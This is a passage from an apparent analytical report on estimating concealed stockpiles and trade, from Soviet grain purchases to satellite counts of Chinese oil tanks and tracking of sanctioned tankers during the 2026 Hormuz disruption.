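The United States also tried to forecast Soviet demand by estimating the harvest. The CIA had been relating weather to Soviet crop yields since 1952, and by the 1970s it was combining weather data and satellite images with the judgement of agronomists. Noren reports that these methods tracked yields fairly well and could signal a large change in the harvest, but in most years their margin of error left import needs uncertain. A 5% error in a harvest of 170 million tonnes is 8.5 million tonnes, nearly three quarters of the wheat the Soviet Union bought from American companies in 1972.

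Even an exact crop estimate would not have been enough to predict Soviet grain imports, because Soviet leaders could choose how to deal with a shortage. In the spring of 1972 Palmby publicly described three options: keep people's diets as they were, go on expanding livestock herds, or ask people to eat less. Each implied a different level of imports. Some imported grain could also go to Eastern European countries that the Soviet Union normally supplied.

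The same concealment would probably fail today if the buyer relied on large American exporters. American reports list some sales to "unknown destinations", so a buyer could still hide its identity for a while, but traders would see the tonnage within a day or two. It could hide more by dividing its orders among countries with weaker reporting rules, but it would need to find more sellers who could keep quiet. Few markets outside farming have a comparable register of sales, and a company placing a bulk order for memory chips can still negotiate with each supplier separately.

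## Satellite counts and China's undisclosed stockpiles

Oil traders can buy estimates of crude stocks based on satellite measurements of many large storage tanks, but they have no equivalent of the weekly report on US grain sales. The satellite estimates matter most for China, the world's largest crude importer, which last disclosed the size of its stocks in December 2017, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports* (2026).

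### Measuring a tank from above

Crude oil evaporates, so many large tanks have a roof that floats on the oil and leaves no space for vapour. Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon (2019), in *Eye in the sky*, explain how this reveals the level of the oil. The tank's wall casts one shadow on the ground outside and another on the roof inside. The length of the outer shadow depends on the full height of the wall, while the length of the inner one depends only on the part of the wall that rises above the roof. The sun's angle affects both equally and cancels out:

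share of the tank filled = 1 − (inner shadow / outer shadow).

In a full tank the inner shadow almost disappears. In an empty one it is as long as the outer shadow.

A tank 80 metres across and 20 metres high holds about 100,500 cubic metres, or 632,000 barrels. If its outer shadow is 25 metres long and its inner one 10 metres, the tank is 60% full and contains about 379,000 barrels. If the inner shadow is 12.5 metres a week later and the outer one is unchanged, the tank is half full and holds 63,000 fewer barrels. Misjudging the inner shadow by one pixel in an image with half-metre pixels changes the estimate by 2% of the tank's capacity, or about 12,600 barrels.

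Synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwaves and records the echoes, works at night and through cloud, when ordinary photographs are useless. The rim of the tank wall is nearer to the satellite than the corner where the wall meets the floating roof, so its echo returns sooner. The roof in the example lies 8 metres below the rim. If the beam arrives at 35 degrees from the vertical, the rim is 8 × cos 35°, or about 6.6 metres, closer to the satellite than the corner. The analyst can calculate the oil level from that difference. Neither method works on a tank with a fixed roof.

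Satellites can also find oil tanks that nobody has listed. Orbital Insight, an American company that sells tank counts, identified 2,100 tanks in China with room for 900 million barrels at the end of 2014, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Orbital Insight Measures China Oil Supply With Satellite Imagery Analysis* (2016). The standard industry database listed 500.

The United States is a good place to check such counts, because the EIA surveys companies that hold at least 90% of the country's oil stocks. Mukherjee and colleagues found that Orbital Insight's estimates differed from the official figure by an average of 5.7%. Complete cloud cover over the main storage sites added almost ten percentage points to the error, compared with clear skies. In a Chinese stock of 1.2 billion barrels, a 5.7% error would be about 70 million barrels.

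### What the images were worth to traders

The EIA measures American oil stocks on Friday morning and publishes the result the following Wednesday. If traders already know from satellites how much oil is in the tanks, the announcement should not move the price. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by tracking cloud cover over ten storage hubs that together have about a third of American capacity. They classed a week as cloudy if even its clearest day was unusually overcast.

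From 2014 to 2018, when the EIA announced a rise in oil stocks one standard deviation larger than expected, the oil price fell by 0.51–0.55% if the week had been cloudy. After a clear week it fell by only 0.05–0.10%, too little to distinguish from chance. From 2007 to 2011, when few traders had satellite estimates, clouds made no significant difference, so it is unlikely that the weather was affecting the oil price in some other way. In the later period, but not the earlier one, option prices also implied more uncertainty about oil after cloudy days than after clear ones.

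The same test gave weaker results for factories in China, whose output is harder to judge from above than the level of oil in a tank. Mukherjee and colleagues measured cloud cover over eight manufacturing cities and found that official surveys of factory activity moved Chinese share prices more after cloudy months, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Valuable satellite data can also stay out of prices for months. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied counts of parked cars outside 67,078 stores belonging to 44 American retailers from 2011 to 2017. For each retailer, they compared the share of parking spaces in use with the share at the same stores a year earlier. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had filled up most and short selling (betting against)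 the 25% whose car parks had emptied most.

Over the three days around the next earnings report, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.66% and the second fell short by 3.10%, a gap of 4.76 percentage points. Prices had barely moved before the report. Short sellers were increasing their bets against the weak retailers about five trading days ahead, while individual investors were buying the same shares. The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and prices became more informative only gradually as more investors adopted them, as Grossman and Stiglitz's model predicts when information is expensive. A stockpile could likewise be obvious to a few subscribers without affecting the market price.

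### Two ways of counting China's oil

*Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator* (Collins 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, compiles commercial satellite estimates of China's oil storage. Between 2016 and early 2024, above-ground tanks held between 850 million and a little over 1 billion barrels of crude. The data company BreakWave put the figure at 942 million in May 2024. Total storage capacity was about 1.8 billion barrels, 30% more than in the United States. It had roughly tripled since 2005, while Chinese oil consumption had doubled.

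The second estimate uses the residual method and needs no satellites, because China still publishes its crude imports, output and refinery use:

change in stocks = imports + domestic output − refinery use.

According to Baird Maritime's *China builds a bigger oil cushion in March, but outlook shifts*, China imported 11.77 million barrels of oil a day in March 2026 and produced 4.49 million, while its refineries processed 14.52 million. That left 1.74 million barrels a day for storage. The surplus for 2025 averaged 1.13 million barrels a day, or more than 400 million barrels over the year. EIA (2026) estimated a similar rate of 1.1 million barrels a day, which brought the total stockpile to nearly 1.4 billion barrels by December.

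Some of the surplus may never have been stored, because the official refinery figures omit some plants that process crude. If those plants used 300,000 barrels a day, the 2025 surplus would shrink by about 110 million barrels. Satellite counts and the surplus calculation can also disagree about whether stocks are rising or falling. Kayrros, a satellite analytics company, measured a fall of about 7 million barrels in above-ground stocks between 5 and 16 March 2026, according to Rigzone's *China Poised to Tap Vast Oil Stocks, FGE Says*. At that month's average surplus, stocks would have risen by about 19 million barrels. Antoine Halff, the company's chief analyst, said the fall might be only normal short-term volatility. The monthly average also may not hold for those 11 days. Oil going into caverns or unrecorded refineries would produce the same mismatch.

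The table below compares estimates of the total, in millions of barrels. The EIA figure for June comes from Mint's *G7 unlocks 100 million barrels* (2026) and the one for September from Cotidianul's *China, campioană absolută la rezerve strategice de petrol* (2026). Sputnik's *媒体：中国炼油厂10月将更多地使用进口原料* (2026) gives the October figure, which is from the cargo-tracking company Vortexa.

| Estimate by | Date | Total |
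|---|---|---|
| BreakWave (above-ground tanks only) | May 2024 | 942 |
| EIA | December 2025 | nearly 1,400 |
| Kayrros (851 commercial, 413 strategic) | March 2026 | 1,264 |
| EIA | June 2026 | 1,492 |
| EIA | September 2026 | 1,460 |
| Vortexa | October 2026 | 1,090 |

By the autumn of 2026, the EIA's estimate was 370 million barrels higher than Vortexa's, about as much as China had imported in the previous six weeks.

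The oil price was a much weaker signal. EIA's *Expanding strategic oil stocks in China support crude oil prices* (2025) estimated that China had added about 900,000 barrels a day to its stockpiles between January and August 2025, which helped keep the price of Brent crude near $68 a barrel when growing world stocks should have lowered it. The additions were about 0.9% of world consumption. With a combined elasticity of just under 0.2, as in the 2026 war, the price rule gives an effect of about 5%, or a little over $3 a barrel. An analyst with only the price could not have separated that effect from the many other influences on oil.

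The subtraction detects changes in stocks with a short lag. China released its official figures for August 2026 on 15 September, and Russell (2026) published the implied change in stocks the same day in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*.

### The loss of Gulf oil in 2026

The war with Iran nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most Gulf oil, and gave China a reason to use its reserves. In the second quarter of 2026, China imported 8.1 million barrels of crude a day, 32% less than in the first, according to EIA's *China's crude oil imports fell in the second quarter* (2026).

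The table shows what the subtraction implies for each month. The April figure comes from Russell (2026), *China kept building its crude stockpile in April despite Iran crisis*, the September figure from UA.News (2026), *China may import over 10 million barrels of oil per day*, and the October figure from Báo Mới (2026), *Trung Quốc nối lại hoạt động tích trữ dầu thô*.

| 2026 | Implied change in stocks (barrels a day) | Over the month (million barrels) |
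|---|---|---|
| March | +1,740,000 | +54 |
| April | +430,000 | +13 |
| May | −500,000 | −16 |
| June | −940,000 | −28 |
| July | +210,000 | +7 |
| August | −640,000 | −20 |
| September | −530,000 | −16 |
| October | +490,000 | +15 |

China was still adding oil in April, two months into the war. The subtraction gives a net withdrawal of 73 million barrels from May to September. Vortexa, which also dates the first withdrawals to May, put the total at 147 million. Unrecorded refineries using about 480,000 barrels a day would explain the whole difference, since the subtraction counts their crude as still in storage. Vortexa's figure would be too high if some oil moved from visible tanks to hidden ones. The EIA estimated that stocks had fallen by 81 million barrels since the first quarter.

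Nearly half of the fall in China's net oil imports in the second quarter of 2026 came from China no longer adding oil to storage. The Center on Global Energy Policy found that net imports were 3.5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier. Refineries processed 1.6 million barrels a day less, and changes in storage accounted for the other 1.9 million. China had been adding 1.57 million barrels a day to storage in the second quarter of 2025, and a year later it was withdrawing 363,000. A country that is building a stockpile can therefore absorb a large loss of imports for a time without drawing on its reserves.

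For the same reason, the disruption did not settle how large the reserves are. Even on Vortexa's figures, China had used only about 12% of its pre-war stock by October. The withdrawals showed that much of the stock existed and that refiners could use it, but they would have looked the same whether China had 1.1 billion or 1.5 billion barrels in storage.

The 370-million-barrel gap between the EIA's and Vortexa's estimates would matter in a longer emergency. Collins modelled a blockade of all China's seaborne oil, starting with 1.44 billion barrels in storage. The stock would last 5 months with no rationing, 13 if refineries cut their use by 35% and 24 if they cut it by 45%. With the 35% cut, China would draw 3.6 million barrels a day from storage, so 370 million barrels would last more than three months. In June 2026, China's refineries processed 18% less oil than a year earlier, about half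 the 35% cut, and the Center on Global Energy Policy found no meaningful decline in economic activity.

### Collins's warning signals

Collins proposed seven signs that China might be preparing for a war or blockade:

- Above-ground crude tanks more than 65% full, or well above their average for the past three and five years.
- Construction of more underground storage.
- More tanker traffic than the visible tanks can explain.
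- New or larger oil pipelines from Russia and Central Asia.
- Greater activity at fuel depots within 500 miles of Taiwan.
- Coal stocks above their three-year and five-year averages.
- Attempts to interfere with radar measurements near storage sites.

The threshold is 65% because the three large state oil companies had typically kept their tanks between 55% and 65% full. Kayrros's total of 1,264 million barrels in March 2026 was 70% of the capacity Collins gave in 2024, so China had passed the threshold unless its capacity had grown to at least 1.94 billion barrels. Some growth was likely, because companies planned to open 11 more commercial sites by 2026, according to the RAND study *China's strategic petroleum reserve as a geoeconomic tool* (Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Patel, 2026). An analyst who relied on this signal alone might have expected China to start a war, but the war that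 broke out began with an American and Israeli attack on Iran.

Tanker deliveries can help estimate how much oil is going into hidden storage near a port. Suppose tankers deliver 60 million barrels in a month, nearby refineries use 45 million, and the visible tanks gain 5 million. The other 10 million must have gone somewhere, perhaps into a cavern. The calculation needs a reliable count of the cargoes, which is difficult when ships switch off AIS, the radio signal that identifies them.

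### What the satellites miss

Caverns at Huangdao, Jinzhou, Zhanjiang and Huizhou can hold at least 100 million barrels, some of them under as much as 100 metres of rock and earth. Satellites cannot measure the oil inside. Analysts would have to look for indirect signs, and Collins suggests the activities of tunnelling contractors, truck traffic, oil vapours and small changes in gravity. Satellite gravity surveys are still too coarse, though he thinks computer analysis could sharpen them.

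Hidden caverns can also distort the figures for visible tanks. Sumit Ritolia, an analyst at the data company Kpler, suggested in The Straits Times' *China taps commercial oil stocks to help weather Iran war shock* that underground reserves might have refilled some of the tanks that supplied the market. If so, stocks in the visible tanks would have fallen by less than China was withdrawing. Vortexa reported in August that the strategic reserves above ground remained largely intact, according to Mint's *How Xi Jinping turned oil from a weakness into a geopolitical weapon* (2026), but that does not rule out a withdrawal from strategic reserves underground.

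Even a perfect count of the barrels would not show which belong to the strategic reserve. China has nine clearly marked strategic bases, but many stand beside much larger commercial tank farms and share their pipelines. Collins found that Chinese commercial stocks fluctuated only about half as much as American ones, which suggests that companies managed them cautiously rather than trading on price. An energy law that took effect in January 2025 lets the state direct the use of company stocks in an emergency. The combined total of strategic and commercial stocks is therefore more useful for estimating how long China could withstand a blockade.

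The division between government and commercial stocks matters more to an analyst trying to work out the government's intentions, but it is uncertain. Kayrros counted 413 million barrels as strategic in March 2026. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, using EIA data for December 2025, report 359 million barrels in government stocks and 1,038 million in commercial stocks.

### Unreported gold

China may also be buying much more gold than it reports. The People's Bank of China, its central bank, publishes its holdings every month, and the reported total rose by about 27 tonnes in 2025 to roughly 2,300. In late 2025 analysts at the French bank Société Générale estimated from trade data that actual purchases that year could reach 250 tonnes, about nine times the reported increase.

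Gold does not lend itself to satellite counts, because it is compact and its owners keep it in vaults. The main evidence is another subtraction:

unreported official buying = net imports + mine output + recycled gold − private purchases − additions to commercial stocks − reported official buying.

The main weakness in the estimate is the figure for private purchases by Chinese households and industry, which is somewhere between 900 and 1,000 tonnes a year. A 10% error in that figure is more than 90 tonnes, about two fifths of the gap between the reported purchases and the Société Générale estimate. Bar size provides a partial check. Central banks usually hold bars of about 400 ounces, the standard in London, while Chinese dealers mostly trade one-kilogram bars, so shipments of large bars from Britain to China may point to an official buyer. However, refiners can melt large bars into small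 ones, and a state bank might buy gold that never enters the official reserves.

### War, sanctions or cheap oil

Analysts who agree about the oil disagree about why China bought it. Collins sees a possible preparation for war. He notes that Germany's coal output nearly doubled between 1933 and 1939, and that its energy industry was on a war footing years before it sent troops into other countries. But 1933 was close to the bottom of the Depression, so part of that increase was recovery. China's caverns would survive air attack much better than ordinary tanks, though Collins notes that they also free up coastal land and cost less to run over time.

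The 2026 disruption gave this interpretation some support. Most of China's oil imports in recent years have passed through the Strait of Malacca, near Singapore, which the US Navy could try to close in a war over Taiwan. ChinaTalk's *China and the Iran War Oil Shock That Wasn’t* considers whether China cut imports as a rehearsal for such a blockade, as part of a private deal with Washington, or out of self-interest, since high oil prices would hurt its customers. The successful cut shows that China could cope with a partial blockade, whether or not its leaders intended it as practice.

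Sanctions give China another reason to stockpile. Sanctioned crude made up about 22% of its reported imports in 2025, according to Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, and some of those supplies looked increasingly insecure. The United States imposed sanctions on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025 and intervened in Venezuela in January 2026, according to Downs's *Where China Gets Its Oil*. The implied surplus reached a record 2.67 million barrels a day in December, between the two events. Stockpiling gold is also consistent with this motive, because Western governments froze a large part of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022 but could not do the same to bars in a Chinese vault.

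The same barrels were also cheap, because buyers of sanctioned crude demand a discount. Axios' *China stockpiled huge amounts of oil before Iran war* (2026) reports that the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies attributed the 2025 surge to low prices, the risk of sanctions and the new energy law, which required companies to hold more reserves. Russell finds that China has tended in recent years to import more when prices fall and less when they rise. The pattern continued during the war. Orders placed in August 2026, when Brent was mostly around $80 a barrel, were expected to lift October's imports to their highest level since March.

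Low oil prices explain when China filled its tanks better than why it kept them full. A trader who had bought at under $70 a barrel would have wanted to sell above $100, but the government was reportedly reluctant to let refiners use their stocks early in the crisis, and refiners cut production instead. That caution makes sense for a country worried about a longer supply interruption from sanctions or a war of its own.

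Crude stocks alone cannot show which of those two fears is behind the stockpiling, because either would lead China to store the same oil in the same tanks. The location of refined fuel could reveal more. Collins expects a government preparing to invade Taiwan to move diesel, petrol and jet fuel to south-eastern China, near the ports and airbases it would use. An importer worried about sanctions, or one buying because prices are low, would have little reason to concentrate fuel there.

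## Tracking tankers that hide their cargoes

Much of the oil in China's tanks came from sellers who hide its route. US sanctions have covered all of Iran's oil exports since May 2019, and Western countries restricted Russian seaborne crude in December 2022. In October 2025 Iran's oil minister told state television that he wished he could reveal the export figures, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s oil sales hit seven-year high despite tougher US sanctions* (2025). Sanctions officials, insurers and oil traders want to know those figures, and several companies sell estimates. Sanctioned oil is a favourable case for detection because the cargoes are huge and customers will pay to have them tracked.

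### Reconstructing a voyage

International rules require large ships on international voyages to carry AIS, which broadcasts their identity, position and speed. The crew also types in the ship's draught, the depth of its hull below the waterline. A tanker normally arrives at an export terminal high in the water, stays for a day or two and leaves several metres deeper. Analysts follow the signal to another port and record a delivery when the ship sits higher again. Port agents, customs records and refineries can confirm the quantity and the type of crude.

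When a tanker stops broadcasting its AIS position, trackers have to reconstruct its voyage from other evidence. Prema's *Middle East and Gulf of Oman Dark Crude Exports Methodology* describes how the data company Kpler does this. Kpler usually first learns of a loading from a source in the market. Satellite pictures may then show the tanker full at the terminal on one date and outside the Gulf on a later one. The last AIS position before the gap and the first one after it also limit where the ship could have gone.

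Satellite radar, which can measure oil tanks when ordinary photographs can't, also locates ships that aren't broadcasting their position, but it doesn't identify them. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) trains a model to estimate a ship's dimensions from radar images, which can shorten the list of candidates. Kpler doesn't rely on any one of these sources alone to confirm a hidden voyage.

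### From draught to cargo

A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so a tracker can work out the added weight from the change in draught. A loading tanker also pumps out the seawater it carried as ballast, and the cargo replaces that weight too:

cargo = water density × waterline area × change in draught + ballast pumped out.

A very large crude carrier 320 metres long and 60 metres wide fills about 90% of that rectangle at the waterline, or 17,280 square metres. Seawater weighs 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre, so each extra metre of draught means the ship is about 17,700 tonnes heavier. If the draught goes from 10 metres to 20.5, the ship has gained about 186,000 tonnes. If it also pumped out 90,000 tonnes of ballast, it loaded 276,000 tonnes of crude. At 7.3 barrels to the tonne, that is about 2 million barrels, the usual load for a ship of this size.

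A 10-centimetre error in the draught changes the cargo estimate by only 13,000 barrels. An analyst who forgot to account for ballast would make a much larger error, missing a third of the cargo. The main danger is that the crew enters a false draught or never updates the old one, so trackers check the figure against pictures of the ship and its earlier voyages.

### What each disguise leaves behind

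A tanker that stops broadcasting its position while riding high and reappears low in the water has loaded somewhere. The length of the gap in its signal limits how far away it could have loaded.

Insurers and ports treat long gaps in a ship's position signal as a warning sign, so some ships broadcast false positions instead. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) identifies between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that probably did this, depending on how strict the test is. One was the *Hyperion*, a tanker on a route between Russia's Pacific ports and China, which falsified its position only when approaching ports. People on the quay could see the ship, so the false signal deceived only distant observers. A satellite image can expose a false position if it shows empty water there.

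Operators also move oil from one tanker to another at sea, so that the ship that delivers it has never called at the sanctioned port. Satellites sometimes detect the two ships side by side. Even if they don't, the transfer leaves one ship higher in the water and the other lower.

Sellers can also relabel the oil as another country's, but people at the receiving port or refinery can often still identify the crude's grade. The supposed country of origin may also appear to export more oil than it produces.

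### How far the trackers disagree

The table below compares estimates of Iranian oil flows in millions of barrels a day, except where it gives totals. The figures for 2018 and 2023 come from EIA's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Product Exports* (2024), which compares Vortexa with the consultancy FGE. For 2024, Kpler's figure is from Baird Maritime and Vortexa's is from EIA's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025). The June 2025 figures come from *China’s Iran Oil Imports Surge in June on Rising Shipments* (Liu, Yap and Tunagur, 2025). The 2026 figures come from Baird Maritime's *Iranian oil flows through Strait of Hormuz* and BOE Report's *US naval blockade squeezes Iran’s oil exports, forces crude onto floating storage* (2026).

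| Period | What the trackers measured | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Iran's exports | FGE 2.03 | Vortexa 2.03 | under 1% |
| 2023 | Iran's exports | FGE 1.59 | Vortexa 1.36 | 17% |
| 2024 | China's imports from Iran | Kpler 1.48 | Vortexa 1.44 | 2% |
| June 2025 | China's imports from Iran | Vortexa over 1.8 (to 20 June) | Kpler 1.46 (to 27 June) | at least 23% |
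| Early March 2026 | Iran's exports | Kpler 16.5 million barrels | TankerTrackers 13.7 million barrels | 20% |
| 13–25 April 2026 | Iranian crude leaving the Gulf of Oman | Vortexa 4 million barrels | Kpler none | |

Iran still sold much of its oil openly in 2018, and the two estimates for that year were almost identical. For 2023, when most of the trade was hidden, they differed by 230,000 barrels a day, or 84 million barrels over the year.

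Exports over short periods are harder to estimate, because counting one supertanker too many or too few in an 11-day window changes the daily rate by about 180,000 barrels. Trackers may also disagree about the day a ship loaded. The last row of the table dates from a US naval blockade of Iran's ports. Only a handful of ships were in question, and Vortexa could not say whether American forces had later stopped any of them.

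Some estimates of tanker exports differ because they cover different periods or products, rather than because the evidence conflicts. In November 2025 the tracking company TankerTrackers reported that Iran had exported nearly 2.3 million barrels of crude a day over the previous four weeks, and The Maritime Executive's *Despite U.S. Sanctions, Iran's Oil Exports Hit Record Levels* gave this as the October figure. For the calendar month, FDD's *Iran’s October Oil Exports Hit 2025 Peak* (2025), which cites TankerTrackers, put crude at 1.93 million barrels a day and all oil at 2.15 million. The campaign group United Against Nuclear Iran estimated nearly 2.2 million, according to Iran International's *Iran oil sales hit seven-year high despite US sanctions, trackers say* (2025).

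Estimates also depend on where a tracker counts the oil. Vortexa figures reported by Iran International imply that Iran exported about 1.98 million barrels a day in June 2025. *China's Iranian crude imports near record high again* (Li, 2025) reports that China imported just over 1.7 million barrels a day that month. Some of the rest was still at sea.

Official figures offer a rough check on trackers' estimates. Iranian officials said in mid-2026 that exports had recovered to their pre-war level of 1.66 million barrels a day, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* (2026). Kpler's average for 2025 was 2% higher, at 1.69 million. But the officials did not say which months the pre-war level covered, and Kpler's figure for February 2026, just before the war, was 2.17 million. Agreement between trackers is also weaker evidence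 than it looks, because they use many of the same signals and satellite images.

A first monthly estimate can appear within days of the month's end. FDD, for example, published its October figures on 5 November. A reliable estimate takes roughly two months from loading, because the oil needs about a month to reach China and may then wait offshore before unloading. Small revisions continue for years. Between June 2024 and March 2025, Vortexa cut its estimate for 2023 by 2% and its estimate for 2020 by 6%.

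### How much shipping is untracked

Iran's fleet is unusual, but many other ships are missing from public tracking. Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, compared satellite images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with the ships' broadcast positions. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity did not appear in public tracking systems. The rules exempt some vessels from carrying AIS, and receivers miss some signals in crowded waters, so an analyst can't assume that an untracked ship is hiding.

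*Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a machine-learning model that groups ships by their behaviour to estimate the amount of crude that tankers carried with AIS switched off. The February 2025 version put this at 7.8 million tonnes a month from 2017 to 2023, or 43% of the world's seaborne crude exports. The July version raised the estimate to 9.3 million tonnes a month, or "nearly half".

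The tonnages are plausible, but the percentages don't match them. World seaborne crude shipments were about 46 million barrels a day before the 2026 war, according to figures from the shipping association BIMCO reported by Maritime Logistics Professional. The study's tonnages equal 1.9 to 2.2 million barrels a day, or 4–5% of that. Its higher percentages could only be right as shares of a total much smaller than world trade. Iran's exports alone averaged about 1 million barrels a day from 2018 to 2023, according to Vortexa, so the study's tonnages would put hidden oil at about twice Iran's exports.

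Evidence from Russian ports suggests that hiding increased with sanctions. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares a satellite radar index of port activity with trade estimates from AIS. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, radar increasingly picked up activity that AIS missed. At the Kavkaz Oil Terminal, an anchorage in the Kerch Strait where ships transfer cargo, radar activity rose about twelvefold relative to the AIS record. The study does not convert the gap into barrels because its radar index measures activity at the berths, not the oil on board.

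### The Gulf in 2026

During the war with Iran, tankers carrying legal oil out of the Gulf also switched off AIS so that Iranian forces could not find them. International guidance allows a captain to do this if broadcasting would endanger the ship, as Cyprus Mail's *More than half of Hormuz tanker routes remain a mystery* (2026) notes. Switching off AIS therefore stopped being a useful sign of smuggling. The data company Signal Group recorded 102 tanker crossings of the Strait of Hormuz between 14 July and early August. AIS was off in 62% of them, and in 79% of those made by crude carriers.

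Public tracking data missed many commercial crossings of the Strait of Hormuz. The US military, which watched the strait from aircraft, ships and satellites, counted nearly 1,000 between 8 April and early June, while a count based on ships' transponders found about 650, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026).

The remaining signals were also less reliable. Kpler (2026) warned that interference with satellite navigation was shifting ships' apparent positions by miles and creating records of port calls that never happened. Washington restricted the release of American satellite photographs of parts of the region. Even confirmed crossings could take days to appear in the data, because Lloyd's List Intelligence counted a ship that was not broadcasting its position only after it came back online (LaRocco, *Iranian Shadow Fleet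 and Greek Affiliated Ships Lead Strait of Hormuz Transits*, 2026). The supertanker *Kiara M*, for example, reappeared outside the strait in June about a week after loading Iraqi crude (Energy Connects, *Dark Hormuz Transits Mount in Sign of Bigger Flows*, 2026).

Producers used silent tankers to shuttle crude through the strait and transfer it to other ships off Oman. In Prema's account, Kpler estimated that 1.9 million barrels a day of non-Iranian crude left through the strait and these transfers between the start of April and 11 June. Refineries and ports had identified the grade of nearly 50 million barrels of the April and May cargoes, and more than 80% of that oil came from the United Arab Emirates. Kpler still recorded a cargo as of unknown origin unless it could trace the oil to a particular terminal, while other companies seem to have credited the same barrels to the Emirates. Kpler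 had found the anomaly and probably knew its cause, but it applied a stricter standard for attribution, so its figures are a minimum.

By August the estimates differed widely. *Covert mideast oil flows are keeping global prices in check* (Longley, Di Paola and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said 9 million barrels a day had crossed the strait over the previous week, while market estimates were around 4 million. People who knew about the shipments told Longley and colleagues that the true flow was above 4 million but would not say by how much. Argus reports that Vortexa projected only 0.94 million through the strait for 14–21 August, but about 4 million from the wider region.

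Kpler's *The nuances of reading Hormuz oil flows data* attributes most such differences to definitions. Some figures cover only crude, while others cover all oil products. A barrel that crosses the strait in one ship and leaves Oman in another may count as a crossing or as an Omani export. Trackers also date barrels differently, by when they load, cross the strait or reappear. These choices could explain much of a twofold gap, but Wright did not publish a definition, so outsiders could not check whether they did.

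The oil price provided some independent evidence. In June the International Energy Agency estimated that the Gulf's supply was down by 14 million barrels a day, about 14% of the world's total, while sources at two large trading companies put the loss at 5–6 million, according to MarineLink's *Lost Gulf Oil Since Start of Iran War* (2026). With a combined elasticity of 0.2, the price rule predicts a rise of about 70% from the agency's figure and 25–30% from the traders'. Brent rose from around $70 a barrel before the war to below $90 in June, which fits the traders' estimate better. But governments had agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency stocks and China was importing less, and either would lower the price regardless of how much oil the ships were carrying.

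Iran's exports became hard to follow in the autumn. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that 22 of 47 Iran-linked tankers in the Gulf had stopped broadcasting. Since 17 September, none of the other 25 had shown a change in draught that would indicate loading. Satellite images of Kharg Island, Iran's main export terminal, showed no silent tankers at the berths between 18 September and 1 November.

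The article offers three explanations. Iran could be filling tanks on land, loading silent ships between satellite passes, or shutting down wells. Before the war, in February, Iran pumped 3.24 million barrels a day and used about half at home. At that rate, 45 days without exports would leave about 73 million barrels to store. Kpler put the country's onshore storage capacity at 86 million barrels in April, when it was already 60% full. Unless Iran had nearly emptied its tanks by September, it must have cut production or exported some oil unseen.

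### Mirror statistics

When ships cannot be tracked, analysts can use mirror statistics, which compare the exports one country records with the imports its partner records for the same trade. If both report honestly, the figures should roughly agree, apart from differences caused by freight costs, time in transit and goods that pass through third countries. A gap that grows where someone has a reason to lie suggests concealment.

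Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used this method in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) to study smuggling into China. For each product, they measured the gap between Hong Kong's reported exports to China and China's reported imports from Hong Kong. Hong Kong exporters had little reason to understate their sales, but Chinese importers paid tariffs on what they declared. Fisman and Wei found that evasion rose by about 3% for each percentage point added to the tax rate. The gap was smaller for a product if similar products carried higher taxes, because importers were declaring the highly taxed goods as the lower-taxed ones.

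This evidence is more convincing than a gap in one national total would be, because poor record-keeping can make any two countries' figures disagree but would not normally make them disagree most where taxes are highest. *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (Fisman and Wei, 2009) compared American imports of antiquities with the exports that the countries of origin recorded. The gap was larger for more corrupt countries, but there was no such pattern for toys, which people have less reason to smuggle.

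The simplest version of this test fails for Iranian oil because neither side reports the trade. Chinese customs have recorded no oil from Iran since July 2022, according to Vietnam Star, but Vortexa estimated that 1.44 million barrels a day went to China in 2024. The EIA reaches a similar total by assuming that Iranian cargoes bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam or an unknown destination end up in China.

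Relabelling creates a mirror gap with a third country instead. Suppose Malaysia records 10 million tonnes of crude exports to China in a year, while China records 60 million tonnes of imports from Malaysia. Freight costs could not explain the difference, so about 50 million tonnes, or 1 million barrels a day, probably came from somewhere else. The customs figures would not show which country, but tanker tracking could narrow it down. China's recorded total for crude imports could still be accurate, so relabelling need not distort estimates of how much oil it is storing.

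Buyers of the Gulf's legal exports in 2026 had less reason to disguise where the cargoes came from, so their customs figures could eventually help check the trackers' estimates. Those figures appear only after the voyage ends and the importer publishes them, so they are better for correcting an estimate than for giving an early warning.

### Smaller cargoes

Crude oil suits ship tracking because it is heavy for its value and leaves from only a few places. In October 2025 Iran needed 53 vessels to move 66.8 million barrels, or about 9 million tonnes, and almost 85% of the oil left from Kharg Island. FDD estimated the revenue at about $4 billion. At $4,000 an ounce, gold worth that much would weigh 31 tonnes and could fit on one cargo aircraft. AI chips can also travel by air. Ship tracking would therefore work best on a hidden buildup that imported ore, coal or fuel in bulk.

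The earlier cases show that ship tracking soon fails for goods moved in smaller tonnages. The wheat that the Soviet Union bought from American companies in 1972 would have filled more than 200 ships of 50,000 tonnes, but a tracker would have seen them only after the companies had signed the contracts. The calcium that the Soviet Union ordered came to 30 tonnes a month and travelled by rail. All the lithium the United States produced in 1953 would have fitted in one small freighter.

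## Off-budget arms finance in Germany after 1933 and Russia after 2022

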